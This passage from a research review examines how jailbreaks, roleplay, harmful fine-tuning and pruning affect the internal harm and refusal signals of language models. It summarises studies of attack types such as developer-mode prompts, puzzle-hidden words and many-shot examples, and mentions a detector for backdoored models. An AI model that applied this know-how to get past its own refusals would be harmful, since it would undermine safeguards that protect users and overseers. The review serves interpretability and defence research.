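The detector correctly passed between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, so it was not simply flagging everything. In most cells of the table, the harmfulness signal survived in a majority of successful attacks, which supports the explanation that a jailbreak weakens a separate refusal signal. But in Llama 2 the harmfulness signal was missing from more than half of the successful persuasion attacks. The same template attacks that left it intact in Llama 2 and Llama 3 also removed it in nearly half of the cases in Qwen2. Some attacks therefore succeed because the model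 fails to recognise the harm, and the type of attack does not determine which cause applies.

The last row covers undisguised harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered, and Latent Guard missed over 40% of them. The models may not have represented these requests as harmful, or Latent Guard may have been testing for a different kind of harm. The second explanation is plausible because Latent Guard did poorly on requests unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations, the Llama 3 and Qwen2 versions caught only about a third of the unsafe messages. On another collection, adding 50 examples of the relevant kind of harm raised the Qwen2 version's detection rate for hateful text from 39.5% to 91.9%. A low score may therefore mean that the model represents the harm in a direction that Latent Guard does not cover.

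Other researchers conclude that jailbreaks usually distort the representation of harm. He, Wang and colleagues, in *JailbreakScope*, trained probes to distinguish harmful from safe prompts in five models, then applied the probes to seven types of jailbreak. They report that, across models and attacks, successful jailbreaks generally shift the activations towards those of safe prompts, amplify components that favour an affirmative reply and suppress those that favour refusal.

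Part of the disagreement may come from what the probes learned. If a model refuses the harmful training prompts and answers the safe ones, a probe can separate them by either harm or refusal. A probe that learned refusal will classify a harmful request as safe when a jailbreak suppresses only the refusal. Zhao and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier studies that measured harm at the end of the prompt, where their own results suggest the model encodes refusal. The probes could be tested on undisguised requests that the model wrongly answers or refuses, which a probe for harm should still classify correctly. An earlier result is closer to that of Zhao and colleagues. According to Kumar and Ahuja, Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that the model accurately represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

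### Roleplay and the start of the reply

In a roleplay jailbreak, the attacker surrounds a harmful request, which can itself be undisguised, with a persona, a fictional or professional scenario and instructions for the reply. Chowdhury and colleagues studied the effect of this context on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Without it, refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Averaged over four such contexts, they fell to 10.4% or less.

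They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, which reduces the risk of measuring a difference in subject. Subtracting the average activations for the harmless requests from those for the harmful ones gives a contrast. Let r be this contrast without roleplay and δ the contrast with it. Their measure is the share of the original contrast that remains:

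$$\rho=\frac{\delta\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert^2}$$

A ρ of 1 means the contrast is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means it has disappeared. When roleplay had overcome a refusal, the distinction between harmful and harmless requests in the late layers of three models largely survived at the request (ρ = 0.75–0.80) but almost vanished at the markers that introduce the reply (ρ = 0.09–0.14). When the model refused despite the roleplay, ρ at these markers was 0.26–0.30.

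Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", after a supposed relay that carries information about harm to the point where the model begins its reply. They note that they have not identified the mechanism of transfer. Even 0.26–0.30 is a large drop from 1, so a weak contrast at the start of the reply does not by itself determine whether the model complies. For the Llama and Qwen models, only the prompts without roleplay included a short general instruction to the assistant. Gemma 2, whose prompts did not differ in this way, showed the same pattern (0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply).

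The researchers then changed the activations at the start of the reply and left the prompt alone. Adding back the missing contrast raised refusals to 100% in the best settings. Removing the contrast from plain harmful requests stopped the model from refusing up to 96.8% of them. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers computed the directions and chose the best settings on the same requests they used for testing.

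In later tests on separate requests, Chowdhury and colleagues took the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B from a prompt without the scenario and inserted them into the same prompt with the scenario. This reduced harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points, while random groups of heads did not have this effect. The reverse replacement increased compliance by only 20.5 points, so these heads cannot account for the scenario's whole effect.

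Restoring refusal this way can also make a model less useful. When the researchers shifted the activations towards the average for prompts without the scenario, refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The shift made the models refuse more in general but did not restore their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Heads that continue and heads that refuse

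Another group of attacks exploits a model's tendency to continue text already begun. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used a form of activation patching to find heads with important differences in output between a refused prompt and a successful attack. They then set the output of each of these heads to zero. They labelled a head a safety head if attacks succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if attacks succeeded less often.

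Strengthening the heads had the opposite effects. On one set of 100 harmful requests, the attack normally succeeded against Llama 2 in 58% of cases. Multiplying the outputs of three safety heads by five reduced this to 16%, while doing the same with three continuation heads raised it to 92%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the attack succeeds because a tendency to continue text, learned in pretraining, competes with refusal. This links the idea of competing objectives to specific heads, at least for this attack. However, the labels "safety" and "continuation" describe how changing a head affects the attack and do not establish what the head computes.

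To learn more about the safety heads, Deng and colleagues borrowed the reversed task of Zhao and colleagues. They measured how often each model correctly identified harmful requests as the strength of the safety heads changed:

| Strength of the safety heads | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | 51.5% | 97.1% |
| 1 (normal) | 89.0% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 44.6% |

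Llama 2 needed the safety heads to recognise harm, but Qwen2.5 recognised it equally well without them. Amplifying them in Qwen2.5 made it answer "No" when given harmful requests, much as a refusal signal should in this task. Deng and colleagues infer that the heads mainly serve recognition in Llama 2 and refusal in Qwen2.5. The very strong amplification might also have impaired Qwen2.5's judgement. The control with harmless requests cannot rule this out, because "No" is the correct answer to those.

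Deng and colleagues turned the competition into a defence. For each token, they run the model normally, with stronger safety heads and with stronger continuation heads, then combine the resulting scores z:

$$z=z_{\text{normal}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}}-z_{\text{continuation}})$$

On the same 100 requests, this reduced the attack's success from 58% to 10% in Llama 2 and from 68% to 7% in Qwen2.5. Using randomly chosen heads instead had almost no effect. The defence lowered Qwen2.5's score on an instruction-following test from 72.5% to 61.6%, but a second model trained to imitate the defended one scored 71.9% and was at least as hard to attack. All these replies stopped after 32 tokens, so the experiments would not detect a model that refuses at first and complies later, as in the tests by Tian and colleagues.

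### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one change in harmfulness or refusal can explain all jailbreaks. Different attacks may strengthen or suppress different features, and an attack may work for only some kinds of harmful request. Their method, LOCA, therefore explains one successful attack at a time, by searching for a small set of changes to the activations that makes the model refuse again.

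LOCA compares the original request, which the model refuses, with the jailbreak version, which it answers. It first matches the tokens of the two prompts, repeating or skipping some because the prompts differ in length. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate directions v, many of which people can interpret from the texts that activate them. For each token i and direction v, LOCA estimates how much closer the model's prediction for the first token of the reply would move to the prediction for the refused request:

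$$d(i,v)=\bigl(\nabla_{h_i}D\cdot v\bigr)\,\bigl((h_i^{\text{original}}-h_i^{\text{jailbreak}})\cdot v\bigr)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two predictions differ. Suppose moving one unit along v reduces D by 0.5, and the two prompts differ by 3 units along v. The estimated reduction is then 1.5. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates everything and repeats. It recalculates because one change can alter the effect of the next.

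Kumar and Ahuja drew their test cases from a collection of 10,800 prompts based on 35 jailbreak methods. In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight changes in early layers. In Gemma 3 27B, it needed about nine, in layers beyond the middle of the network. Two earlier methods, adapted for this comparison, usually failed even after 20 changes. In Llama's early layers, most of the selected tokens belonged to the user's request, but by the middle of the network the selection had shifted towards the template markers. This agrees with the two positions that Zhao and colleagues identified.

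In one case, an attack told Llama that it was in a special developer mode. Two changes in layer 11 were enough to restore refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened one that responds to harmless requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the attack had suppressed a signal of harm and made the request look like ordinary programming. The explanation was less clear in layer 3, where the last of five changes strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions.

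These results show that a few changes can reverse a particular jailbreak, but they are weaker evidence that jailbreaks have no common cause. Different features in early layers may all affect the same refusal direction later on, and LOCA does not test whether they do. LOCA also picks one change at a time, so it may not find the smallest possible set. Most of the measurements count a refusal as restored if the first token matches that of the original refusal. Kumar and Ahuja report cases where this shortcut fails. Tian and colleagues observed replies that open with a refusal and continue with harmful content, which is a reason to take these failures seriously.

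### Signs of harm after harmful fine-tuning

Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals without disguising a request. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models then complied with 97–98% of a set of harmful cybersecurity requests. If the training had also erased the models' internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, a probe should no longer detect it.

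The researchers trained a probe for each layer on 300 harmful and 300 benign requests, before and after fine-tuning. They measured accuracy as the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. In the late layers, the AUC remained above 0.97 in all three models, and the curves before and after fine-tuning nearly coincided.

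Zhao and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 harmful examples. The models began to answer harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal at the end of these requests hardly changed. A refusal direction recomputed after fine-tuning could still make the models refuse harmless requests, though its effect weakened slightly as the number of examples grew. Fine-tuning apparently left much of the refusal mechanism intact and changed when the models used it.

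Tian and colleagues trained new probes on each fine-tuned model, so the high AUC shows only that the activations still contain information that separates the two groups. The original model may have used that information in a different form, or not at all. Even a model without safety training would probably represent the difference between a request for malware and an ordinary programming question, because doing so helps it predict text. A probe could use that difference without detecting anything that once caused refusals.

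Steering comes closer to showing that a model uses a signal. In the reversed task, changing the harmfulness direction changes what Qwen2 and Llama 3 reply about harm, but this doesn't show that the same signal normally triggers refusal. Showing that would require tracing how attention carries the signal from the end of the request to the end of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues leave to future work.

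Developers can use an internal signal to detect attacks even when it doesn't change the model's response. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues built a detector in 2024 for models with a hidden backdoor. It used a difference-in-means direction from simple questions about whether the model was doing something dangerous, and identified the triggered behaviour with an AUC above 0.99. Such detectors can still fail on new kinds of harm, as Latent Guard's results on unfamiliar requests show.

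Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 2 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 27B is one of the few exceptions. The tests require access to a model's activations, so outsiders cannot repeat them on commercial models. Zhao and colleagues present their result as proof that harm and refusal can be separate in a language model, and say that larger models may represent them differently. The safety heads of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 seem to do different jobs, even though the models are about the same size.

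## Circuit studies in which recall and refusal compete

Experiments on refusal directions measure whether a model answers, but not what happens to the knowledge it would need to answer. A model that refuses might never recall the relevant fact, or it might recall the fact and then suppress it. To tell these apart, researchers have to trace recall and suppression in the same run. A few have done so, mostly with harmless facts.

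### Forbidding the right answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told the chat version of Llama 2 to answer truthfully with a single word, but never to say a certain word. They then gave it a prompt such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The two instructions conflict if the forbidden word is "California", but not if it is "Florida".

The researchers saw this as a small-scale version of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had proposed as a cause of jailbreaks. Because earlier work had described how models recall such facts, the researchers could focus on how Llama 2 suppresses them.

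On average, forbidding Llama 2 to give the correct answer made the odds of that answer more than 1,000 times lower than forbidding a wrong one did. A drop that large takes a probability of 99% down to about 9%. But the study included only facts that the model normally got right and for which the ban cut the odds at least a hundredfold, so the average describes cases where suppression works well and doesn't measure how reliably Llama 2 obeys a ban.

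To find the components responsible, they used the fact that the final vector at the last token is a sum. In the 7-billion-parameter model it has 1,057 terms: the initial vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and those of 32 feed-forward layers. They took a run without a conflict and replaced one term rᵢ with the same term from a run with a conflict. The importance of the component is the resulting change in the log-odds LO of the correct answer:

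$$\mathrm{LO}\Bigl(r_i^{\text{conflict}}+\sum_{j\neq i}r_j^{\text{no conflict}}\Bigr)-\mathrm{LO}\Bigl(\sum_j r_j^{\text{no conflict}}\Bigr)$$

A strongly negative value means the component helps suppress the answer. The measure covers only a component's direct effect on the prediction, not its effect on other components.

Replacing the 35 most important terms together (28 from attention heads and 7 from feed-forward layers) suppressed the answer as strongly as a real ban. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions needed 36 and 34 terms, although they have far more components. In his own write-up of the project, Miles Wang gives 41 for the smallest model, but adds that the top 15 produced about 80% of the effect.

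On average, the heads seem to find the forbidden word and lower its score, but individual heads vary widely. The ten most important heads gave 19.6% of their attention to that word on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads, and their weights tended to lower the score of whatever word they read. The top head gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention, while another of the 35 gave it 0.04%. One head outside the group attended to the word more than that second head did and had a stronger tendency to lower the score of words it read, yet it had little effect. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how even one of the heads finds the forbidden word.

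When the ban covered the correct answer, the model usually gave the next-best answer from the run without a conflict, skipping close variants of the correct one. For example, if "Football" and its variants came first and "Tennis" next, it answered "Tennis". This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model recalls the fact as usual and then lowers the scores of a few words. The ban comes before the question, so it could also change how the model processes the subject's name, which the analysis of the last token would not show.

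Suppression could also affect a word that was not forbidden. When the instructions forbade the irrelevant word "floor", Llama 2 gave the correct answer, "California", a probability of 96.3%. An innocuous mention of California elsewhere in the instructions reduced this to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Restoring the normal output of the top suppressing head raised the probability of "California" to 37.3%, and restoring three heads and four feed-forward layers raised it to 94.3%. The weights were the same throughout, so the model had not lost the fact. The attack also worked on the 13-billion-parameter version. The researchers found no equivalent for the largest version, but they had not studied its heads in the same detail.

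Wang and colleagues describe the mechanism as closer to "messy heuristics" than to a simple algorithm. They suggest that Llama 2 may just not be very capable, or that heads and layers may be the wrong units for understanding it. The comparison with safety training is also limited, because the ban was a prompt instruction about one word, whereas a safety-trained model has to recognise a whole class of requests and usually changes its entire reply.

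### When the ban fails

The filtering in *Forbidden Facts* removed the cases in which suppression failed, which are the ones most like a jailbreak. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, kept them. He gave Qwen2.5 7B 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, including facts, idioms and everyday knowledge, and forbade that answer. He sampled 16 replies to each. If P₀ is the probability of the answer without a ban, the probability of a violation was roughly

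$$p=\sigma(-2.95+2.76\,P_0)$$

where σ is here the logistic function. Violations rose from 5% of replies when P₀ was below 0.2 to 44% when it was at least 0.8. So the more strongly the model favours an answer, the harder it is to suppress, although prompts with the same P₀ varied widely.

Rana then compared successes and failures among the prompts with the highest P₀. In the last layer, the feed-forward part raised the forbidden word's score by 9.7 in successes and 12.4 in failures. Attention lowered it by 1.2 in successes and 0.8 in failures. Together, these differences make the word's odds about 24 times higher in failures if all other scores stay the same. The heads attended to the forbidden word about equally in both groups, so the failures did not come from a lack of attention to it.

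He also used activation patching, replacing the vector at the last position with the one from a run without the ban. This had almost no effect before layer 18 of 28 and large effects near the end. A large effect at the last layer is unavoidable, because the vector there fully determines the prediction. The near-zero effect in earlier layers is more informative, because it shows that the ban changes the vector at the last position only late in the computation.

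Ironic rebound occurs when forbidding a word makes a model more likely to produce it. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in nine open models in *Don't Think of the White Bear* and found it in 27% of the cases where the ban failed. They disabled attention heads one at a time and found that 15–20 heads, mostly in middle layers, typically accounted for at least 80% of the effect. Other heads suppressed the word, and the strongest of these were around layers 8–13. However, the comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, so the effect may come partly from mentioning the word rather than from forbidding it.

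### Tracing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Whole heads and layers may be the wrong units. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used smaller units, called features, to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement model that imitates the feed-forward layers with 30 million features, most of them inactive on any given text. They then drew attribution graphs, each of which shows how the features active on a single prompt strengthen or weaken each other and the model's prediction of the next token. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes the method in detail.

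The replacement model does not copy the original exactly, so the graph includes "error nodes", which nobody can interpret, for whatever the copy fails to reproduce. The replacement model also reuses the original's attention patterns, which the graph leaves unexplained. A graph is therefore a hypothesis, which the researchers tested by changing the features in Claude itself. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases come from these successes.

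### A refusal that recognition switches off

One set of cases involves refusals caused by missing knowledge. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name to the model, Claude replied that it could not find a record of him. In the graph, features for ordinary user–assistant dialogue directly activated a group of "can't answer" features, so declining appears to be the default. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibited the "can't answer" features, and Claude answered "Basketball".

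The results of the interventions were mostly consistent with this account. Activating the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport. Inhibiting them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it give an uncertain reply. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be very strong to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

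This default can fail when Claude recognises a name but cannot recall the answer. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Claude decline. For a less familiar researcher, these features were inactive and Claude declined without any intervention. Claude gave the false answer because it could not recall a correct title and the familiar name had switched off its usual refusal.

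Refusals of harmful requests use different features, but they also seem to depend on a general signal. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, activate more general "harmful request" features, which lead to a refusal. Replacement models trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model many separate kinds of harm and that later training connects them.

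### One jailbreak, step by step

The jailbreak they examined hid a dangerous word in a small puzzle. Claude solved the puzzle, began to give harmful information, and refused to continue after one sentence. The relevant features changed during the reply:

| Point in the reply | Internal features | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first word | Separate features contributed pieces of the hidden word, but none represented the dangerous subject as a whole | Wrote the word |
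| Just after the word | Features for the subject and for a request for instructions were active but not combined. Two features related to harm or refusal reached about 30% and 10% of their level for an undisguised request | Continued |
| After restating the request | Features for the complete dangerous request reached about 80% of that level | Continued, with about a 5% chance of starting a refusal |
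| After the first sentence | "Harmful request" features combined with features for the start of a new sentence | Refused |

To test whether Claude had failed to combine the subject with the request, the researchers strongly activated a feature for the complete request just after the hidden word. This activated "harmful request" features and could make Claude refuse immediately. Activating more general features for the subject raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

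Two of the explanations for jailbreaks therefore apply to the same reply. At first, Claude did not recognise the harm. Later, its activations represented the dangerous request, but the tendency to finish a grammatical sentence was stronger than the tendency to refuse. Deng and colleagues found a similar competition between continuation and refusal in the attention heads of two smaller models.

The account of the final step is incomplete. When the researchers switched off the "new sentence" features and held attention patterns fixed, Claude mostly refused directly. With the features still off but attention patterns free to change, Claude kept complying, so attention must have played an important part that the graph did not show. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later extended the graphs to explain attention patterns. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*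 introduces a way to trace circuits without a replacement model or patching.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a related attack that disguised the same word more simply and failed. The researchers expected Claude to refuse for the same reason as before, but the graph contained no features specific to the complete dangerous request. This suggested that the requested action hardly mattered. Claude still refused when they replaced the action with a harmless one, so it evidently has more than one way of arriving at a refusal. The graph did not show why it refused here, because the "harmful request" features mostly traced back to error nodes.

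### Do redundant recall paths make jailbreaks unavoidable?

Hochman and colleagues found that different sets of layers can produce the same fact. Some people conclude from results like this that developers can never fully prevent jailbreaks. The argument has four premises:

1. A model can reach the same harmful knowledge by many internal paths.
2. Safety training blocks the particular paths that its training prompts activate.
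3. There are too many paths for developers to find and block them all.
4. For every path that remains open, some prompt activates it.

If all four are true, some prompt will always produce the harmful answer.

Hochman and colleagues found evidence of many paths, but it is limited because it comes only from patched runs. Lindsey and colleagues started from unmodified prompts and found parallel paths in almost every case. For example, when Claude named the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path led from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another led directly from Dallas to Austin.

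Parallel paths are not necessarily substitutes for each other, however. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three ways in which components can combine, called AND, OR and ADDER gates, and uses two kinds of intervention to tell them apart. For two paths to the same answer, the logic is as follows:

| Gate | Disrupt one path in a normal run | Restore one path in a disrupted run |
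|---|---|---|
| AND | The answer is lost | The answer stays lost |
| OR | The answer survives | The answer returns |
| ADDER | The answer becomes weaker | The answer partly returns |

The argument depends on OR gates, in which one open path is enough. The paths in the Dallas example look more like an ADDER. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Claude answered "Sacramento", even though the direct link from Dallas to Austin was still there. The test is confounded, however, because the new features also promoted "Sacramento".

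The premise about safety training is the weakest. A model can refuse without blocking any path to a fact if the refusal acts on the result or replaces the whole reply. Suppose there are ten independent paths, and safety training blocks each with a probability of 95%. The chance that at least one stays open is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. But if refusal depends on one check that applies whichever path the model uses, adding more paths makes no difference. In *Forbidden Facts*, much of the suppression acted directly on the final prediction, where the results of all the paths come together. The general "harmful request" features in Claude respond to what the user wants, regardless of how the model would recall the answer. The premise is more plausible for model editing and unlearning, which are meant to change the knowledge itself.

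Training might close every path even if developers can't list them all, because refusal training already works on many harmful requests that it never included. A path that appears in a patched run may also have no prompt that activates it, because patching can mix vectors from different prompts into a state that no single text would produce.

Many jailbreaks also work in a way the argument does not describe. An attack that weakens the refusal signal, like those Zhao and colleagues measured, could succeed even if the model had only one path to each fact. Redundancy may matter more in refusal than in recall. It could help the defender there, because an attack that avoids one trigger for refusal may still activate another.

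To test directly whether a jailbreak finds a new route to knowledge, researchers could switch off a model's refusal and trace how it recalls the answer to an undisguised harmful question. They could then restore refusal and trace the same answer under a successful jailbreak. If the path is the same, the jailbreak has not found a new route. None of the studies described here made this comparison. Jailbreaks may still be impossible to eliminate, because a model has to classify an unlimited variety of requests and its heuristics can misfire, as they did when Llama 2 suppressed "California". But the difficulty would then lie in recognising and refusing harmful requests, and it would remain even if each fact had a single location in the weights.

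## Disabling parameters to find what harmful answers depend on

Circuit studies follow the activations on individual prompts. Researchers can also study the weights to find out what a model keeps after safety training. They compare the weights before and after training, or set some of them to zero and see which abilities the model loses. Several of these experiments use harmful text.

### Toxic vectors that training leaves in place

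Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied insults and obscenities in GPT-2 medium, a model with 355 million parameters. They trained a probe that told toxic online comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. Each feed-forward neuron adds its value vector when its key matches the input, so they looked for the value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors raised the scores of swear words and insults. Subtracting a scaled copy of one of them from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.305, on a scale from 0 to 1.

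They then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), using 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. The toxic keys and values had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 to their original versions. Small changes elsewhere in the model had added up to an offset that moved the activations away from the toxic keys, so the model used the toxic values less.

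To test this explanation, Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the toxic keys by ten. If DPO had reduced the match between an input and a key from 2 to 0.2, for example, this would bring it back to 2. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about where it had started, without reducing the general quality of the text. They present this as a mechanistic explanation of why jailbreaks work. The result shows that the model still had its toxic vocabulary, but they restored the toxicity by changing weights and did not test whether a jailbreak prompt moves the activations back towards the same keys. The result also may not extend to correct instructions for something dangerous, which take much more knowledge to write than swear words.

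Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, dispute part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They took four models that had not been trained with DPO and set the 256 most toxic neurons in each to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, this should have reproduced most of its effect.

| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 toxic neurons changed | Share of DPO's effect |
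|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% |

Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons. After DPO, 52–58% of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that contributed less into four groups, by whether their value vectors pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations had been positive or negative. Changing all four groups together reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. This result is weaker than it appears because the groups leave out every neuron whose shift increased toxicity.

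Both papers find that safety training leaves the value vectors almost unchanged. They differ on how much of the improvement comes from the model using the toxic vectors less. If Yang and colleagues are right, developers cannot expect to reproduce safety training by switching off a few toxic neurons.

A distributed offset can also fail on some inputs. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) examined models trained on an artificial grammar in which some inputs counted as unsafe. The weight changes from safety training affected unsafe inputs most strongly and jailbroken versions of them less.

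### Fine-tuning as a wrapper

More generally, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes that when a model has learned an ability f in pretraining, fine-tuning often leaves f unchanged and adds a small transformation g, called a wrapper. The model then computes g(f(x)) for an input x.

They pretrained small models on tasks that included counting the letter "a" in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a". A model could therefore get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one, which makes g(n) = n + 1. Such a model correctly answers 5 for a string with four "a"s and five "b"s, but it also answers 5 for a string with four "a"s and two "b"s, where the correct answer is 2.

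The models did learn such a shortcut when pretraining had included very little counting of "b" and fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly. Removing 5–15 neurons restored their ability to count "a" and made them worse at the new task. Probes could still read the number of "a"s from the activations. Fine-tuning with larger steps changed the original ability more, so fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper.

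In a more realistic test, the researchers trained models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 44–56%, depending on the step size used in fine-tuning, compared with 31% for the model pretrained without twists. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. The fine-tuned model's loss, which is better evidence, fell within 30–300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

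If the wrapper account is right, a developer could accidentally remove a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for an unrelated purpose. But Jain and colleagues removed neurons from models that count letters, and DPO seems to work differently, since it spreads its changes throughout the model. Lee and colleagues suspect this is because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises departures from the original model's predictions.

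### Pruning as a lesion test

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that chat models need to write harmful answers. They used pruning, which sets selected weights to zero. They compare this to lesion studies in neuroscience, where the abilities a patient loses after brain damage give clues to what the damaged region does. For example, a patient with damage to one region may understand speech but be unable to produce it.

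To choose the weights, they first computed the loss on a harmful answer and its gradient for each weight. The importance of a weight W is the average over many examples of

$$I(W)=W\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial W},\qquad L=-\log P(\text{harmful answer}\mid\text{request})$$

Setting the weight to zero changes it by −W, so the loss changes by approximately −I. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and its gradient is −0.2, then I = 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.1. Removing the weight raises the loss by about 0.1, which makes the harmful answer roughly 10% less probable. The weights with the most negative scores therefore support harmful answers most. Because the score is only an approximation and is calculated for each weight separately, it only identifies candidates for removal. Testing the model after removing them shows whether harmful answers depend on them.

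Orgad and colleagues calculated the scores from 412 harmful requests and the answers each model gave once its refusal was disabled. They also scored the weights on 412 ordinary instructions and kept the weights that mattered for those instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B, this left about 0.0005–0.001% of the weights to remove. For the Llama model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 of its 8 billion weights.

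If harmful answers disappear without these weights, the weights are necessary for them. They are not sufficient, because a model that keeps only these weights stops working. They might also only pass on a signal that other weights produce. The distinction matters in practice. Researchers had found small sets of weights whose removal makes a model unsafe, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) notes that freezing these weights during later fine-tuning was not enough to keep the model safe.

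### What happened to harmful answers

Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on harmful requests from a different collection, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. An automatic judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance and for specific, relevant information, so a compliant but vague answer scored low.

The most demanding test disabled refusal and also supplied the beginning of a compliant answer. Llama's score fell from 0.67 to 0.35 after pruning. The pruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.13 and the 32-billion-parameter one 0.46. On requests from the same collection as the pruning examples, pruning cut the same attack's score by 92–97%, allowing for a loss of up to 10 percentage points on a general-knowledge test. The two tests used different settings, but the comparison suggests that pruning works less well on unfamiliar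 requests.

The researchers also tried other families of attack, with these average scores before and after pruning:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| Translation combined with roleplay | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Encoded request | Could not decode it | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
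| Optimised suffix | 0.281 → 0.002 | Attack ineffective | Attack ineffective |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

When the researchers only supplied the beginning of an answer, the pruned models typically went back to refusing. When the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often produced repetitive or incoherent text, so more frequent refusal can't account for the whole effect.

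The last attack in the table, many-shot jailbreaking, fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. Pruning Llama was much less effective against this attack. With 16 examples, the pruned model scored slightly higher than the original (0.245 versus 0.218). The examples may show the model how to answer and so make it depend less on the pruned weights, but Orgad and colleagues did not test this.

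### Shared weights and two controls

The same weights seem to support many kinds of harmful answer. When Orgad and colleagues selected weights using only requests for malware, pruning those weights also substantially reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. They excluded requests that fit both the pruning and test categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. The weights selected for different harms overlapped considerably with each other, but barely with those selected for general-knowledge questions.

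The pruned weights therefore probably don't contain the knowledge needed for each answer, since writing malware and writing hate speech require very different information. They more likely support something the answers share, such as complying with the kinds of requests that safety training covers.

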